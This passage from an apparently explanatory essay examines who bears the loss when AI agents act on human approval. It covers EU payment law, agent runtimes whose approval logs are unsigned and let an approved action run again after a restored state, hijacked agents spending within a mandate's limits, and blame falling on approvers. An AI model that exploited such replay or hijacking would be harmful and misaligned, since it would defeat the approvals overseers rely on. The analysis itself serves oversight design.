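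| What happened | Likely position under EU payment law | What a signed mandate would show |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the company approved the payment | Unauthorised, so the bank refunds it | No valid mandate exists |
| The bookkeeper approved 480 euros to the printing firm, and 4,800 went to a stranger | Unauthorised, because nobody consented to that payment | The mandate is for a different payment |
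| The office computer showed the printing firm's payment, and the bookkeeper approved the stranger's without checking the device | Open to dispute over consent and gross negligence | A valid mandate for the stranger's payment |
| The invoice was false, and every screen correctly showed the stranger's account | Authorised, so the company usually bears the loss | A valid mandate for the stranger's payment |

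In the third row, the legal question is what the bookkeeper consented to. The mandate shows only what the bookkeeper's key signed and can't prove what was on the screen. It is still better evidence than a log entry, because it shows that nobody altered the payment after the approval.

Mandates that set limits in advance can also fail to cap total spending. Kodathala and colleagues tested the protocol's sample software and found that an agent couldn't change a payee or currency that the user had fixed. But the budget limited total spending only if the developer using the software kept a running total. Without one, two payments that were each within the budget both went through. Each payment would match the signed mandate afterwards, even if the two together exceeded what the user had agreed to spend.

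The directive also allows payers to consent to a series of payments in advance, so a bank could argue that every payment within the mandate's limits was authorised. If an adversary hijacked the agent and spent money within those limits, the customer would have to argue that consent to the agent's purchases didn't extend to purchases made by an adversary. The directive predates such agents and doesn't resolve this question.

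The last row of the table seems harsh, since the bookkeeper did nothing unreasonable, and lawmakers have started to soften it by making banks cover some losses from payments the customer approved. Under the EU's newer rules on checking payees' names, a bank that fails to check can be liable for the resulting loss, while a customer who ignores a warning may lose the right to a refund. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 that banks should also refund customers deceived by somebody posing as their bank. Britain goes further, and since October 2024 has required its banks to reimburse most consumers and very small businesses for authorised push payment fraud, up to 85,000 pounds per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost.

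### The records that agents keep

Outside payments, approvals of AI agents' actions leave much weaker evidence. In an October 2026 study, Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the software that developers use to run agents, and concluded that none produces an approval record a third party could verify. They based this conclusion on reading the runtimes' programming interfaces and did not test it by running them. One of the ten, smolagents, has no built-in approval step. The audit excluded Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

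The runtimes that record approvals store them as plain, unsigned values. If the bookkeeper's assistant ran on one of them, the evidence of approval might be the word "true" in a file on the company's server. Anyone who can edit that file could presumably change the record after the loss, and the bookkeeper could not prove that it had been changed.

An unaltered record can also mislead. In five runtimes, including toolkits from OpenAI and Google, Kodathala and colleagues restored an earlier state of the run after an approved action had executed, and the action executed again. If the action were a payment, an investigator would find two payments and one approval, with nothing to show which payment the approver had meant. This happens because the approval has no expiry date or one-time number of its own. Developers can add these and sign their records, but they have to know that the runtime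 doesn't do it for them.

Better designs exist, such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which ties each approval to a digest of the action and accepts it only once. Even so, an outsider might have trouble checking its records. The toolkit writes decimal numbers as Python does, and for three of five sample numbers, a checking program in another language would compute a different digest. A genuine approval would then look invalid, which is safer than a false one looking valid but not much help in a dispute. For a record to be useful to a court or an insurer, both sides need to agree exactly how to write down an action before they sign it.

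### Who takes the blame?

A record that names the approver can also do harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone, in Elish's account, protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the operator's expense.

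One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but not whether the valve had closed. The operators believed it had, and they cut back the emergency cooling. A prompt that shows "python3 setup.py" is similarly limited, since it accurately reports a command but leaves people to guess its effect.

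Approval prompts can easily put people in this position. If a company's agent deletes a customer's records, the company can name an employee who approved the deletion, and the agent's maker can point out that the product required approval. But the employee may have seen only a one-line description, after fifty other prompts that day. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, if an AI system causes harm and somebody questions compliance, it will matter how closely the person in charge followed the maker's instructions.

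Stronger records could make this worse. Anyone who looked only at the Bybit signatures would conclude that the signers had agreed to give away the wallet. If NIST's project succeeds in tying every agent's action to a person's authorisation, it will produce strong evidence against approvers, including those whose screens showed them false information.

Defenders of named approvers reply that having none is worse, because the user can then blame the agent, the company can blame the agent's maker, and the maker can blame whoever wrote the malicious web page. A named approver has a reason to read the request and the authority to refuse it, and investigators have someone to question. This is presumably what Singapore's framework means by making people "meaningfully accountable". Banks and hospitals have long relied on signatures for similar reasons.

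This reply is convincing if the approver could have told the harmful request from a harmless one. If they couldn't, the threat of blame can only make them refuse more requests of every kind. In the payment example, suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the approver sees only the assistant's own description. If fear of blame leads them to refuse an extra 10% of all requests, the company loses about 4 euros per request, because the useful work it gives up is worth more than the harm it avoids.

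The Common Criteria reach a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. According to the standard, without a trusted path nobody can reliably hold a person responsible for what a system did, because an untrusted program might have stolen the person's password or shown them false information. On this view, an independent display protects against attacks and is also necessary for holding the approver responsible.

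The approver also has to understand the display. The AI Act's rule on AI literacy, which already applies to ordinary systems such as the bookkeeper's assistant, requires companies to take measures to support the knowledge of staff who use them. The 2026 amendment adds that companies needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. That is reasonable, since no employer can promise what an employee will learn, but it means a company can meet this duty and still have an approver who can't judge the requests.

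It would make more sense to hold approvers responsible for what their display showed and what they had the time and training to judge, and to hold whoever chose the display responsible for the rest. A bookkeeper who approves 4,800 euros to an unknown account, correctly shown on the bank's device, has made an avoidable mistake. If the assistant wrote the only text the bookkeeper saw, the people who built or bought the system are responsible. Companies can settle part of this in advance. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* reports that the framework recommends dividing responsibility among decision makers, product teams and security teams, and using contracts to allocate it between companies. Such a contract could name who must supply the approver's display and make them pay if it is wrong.
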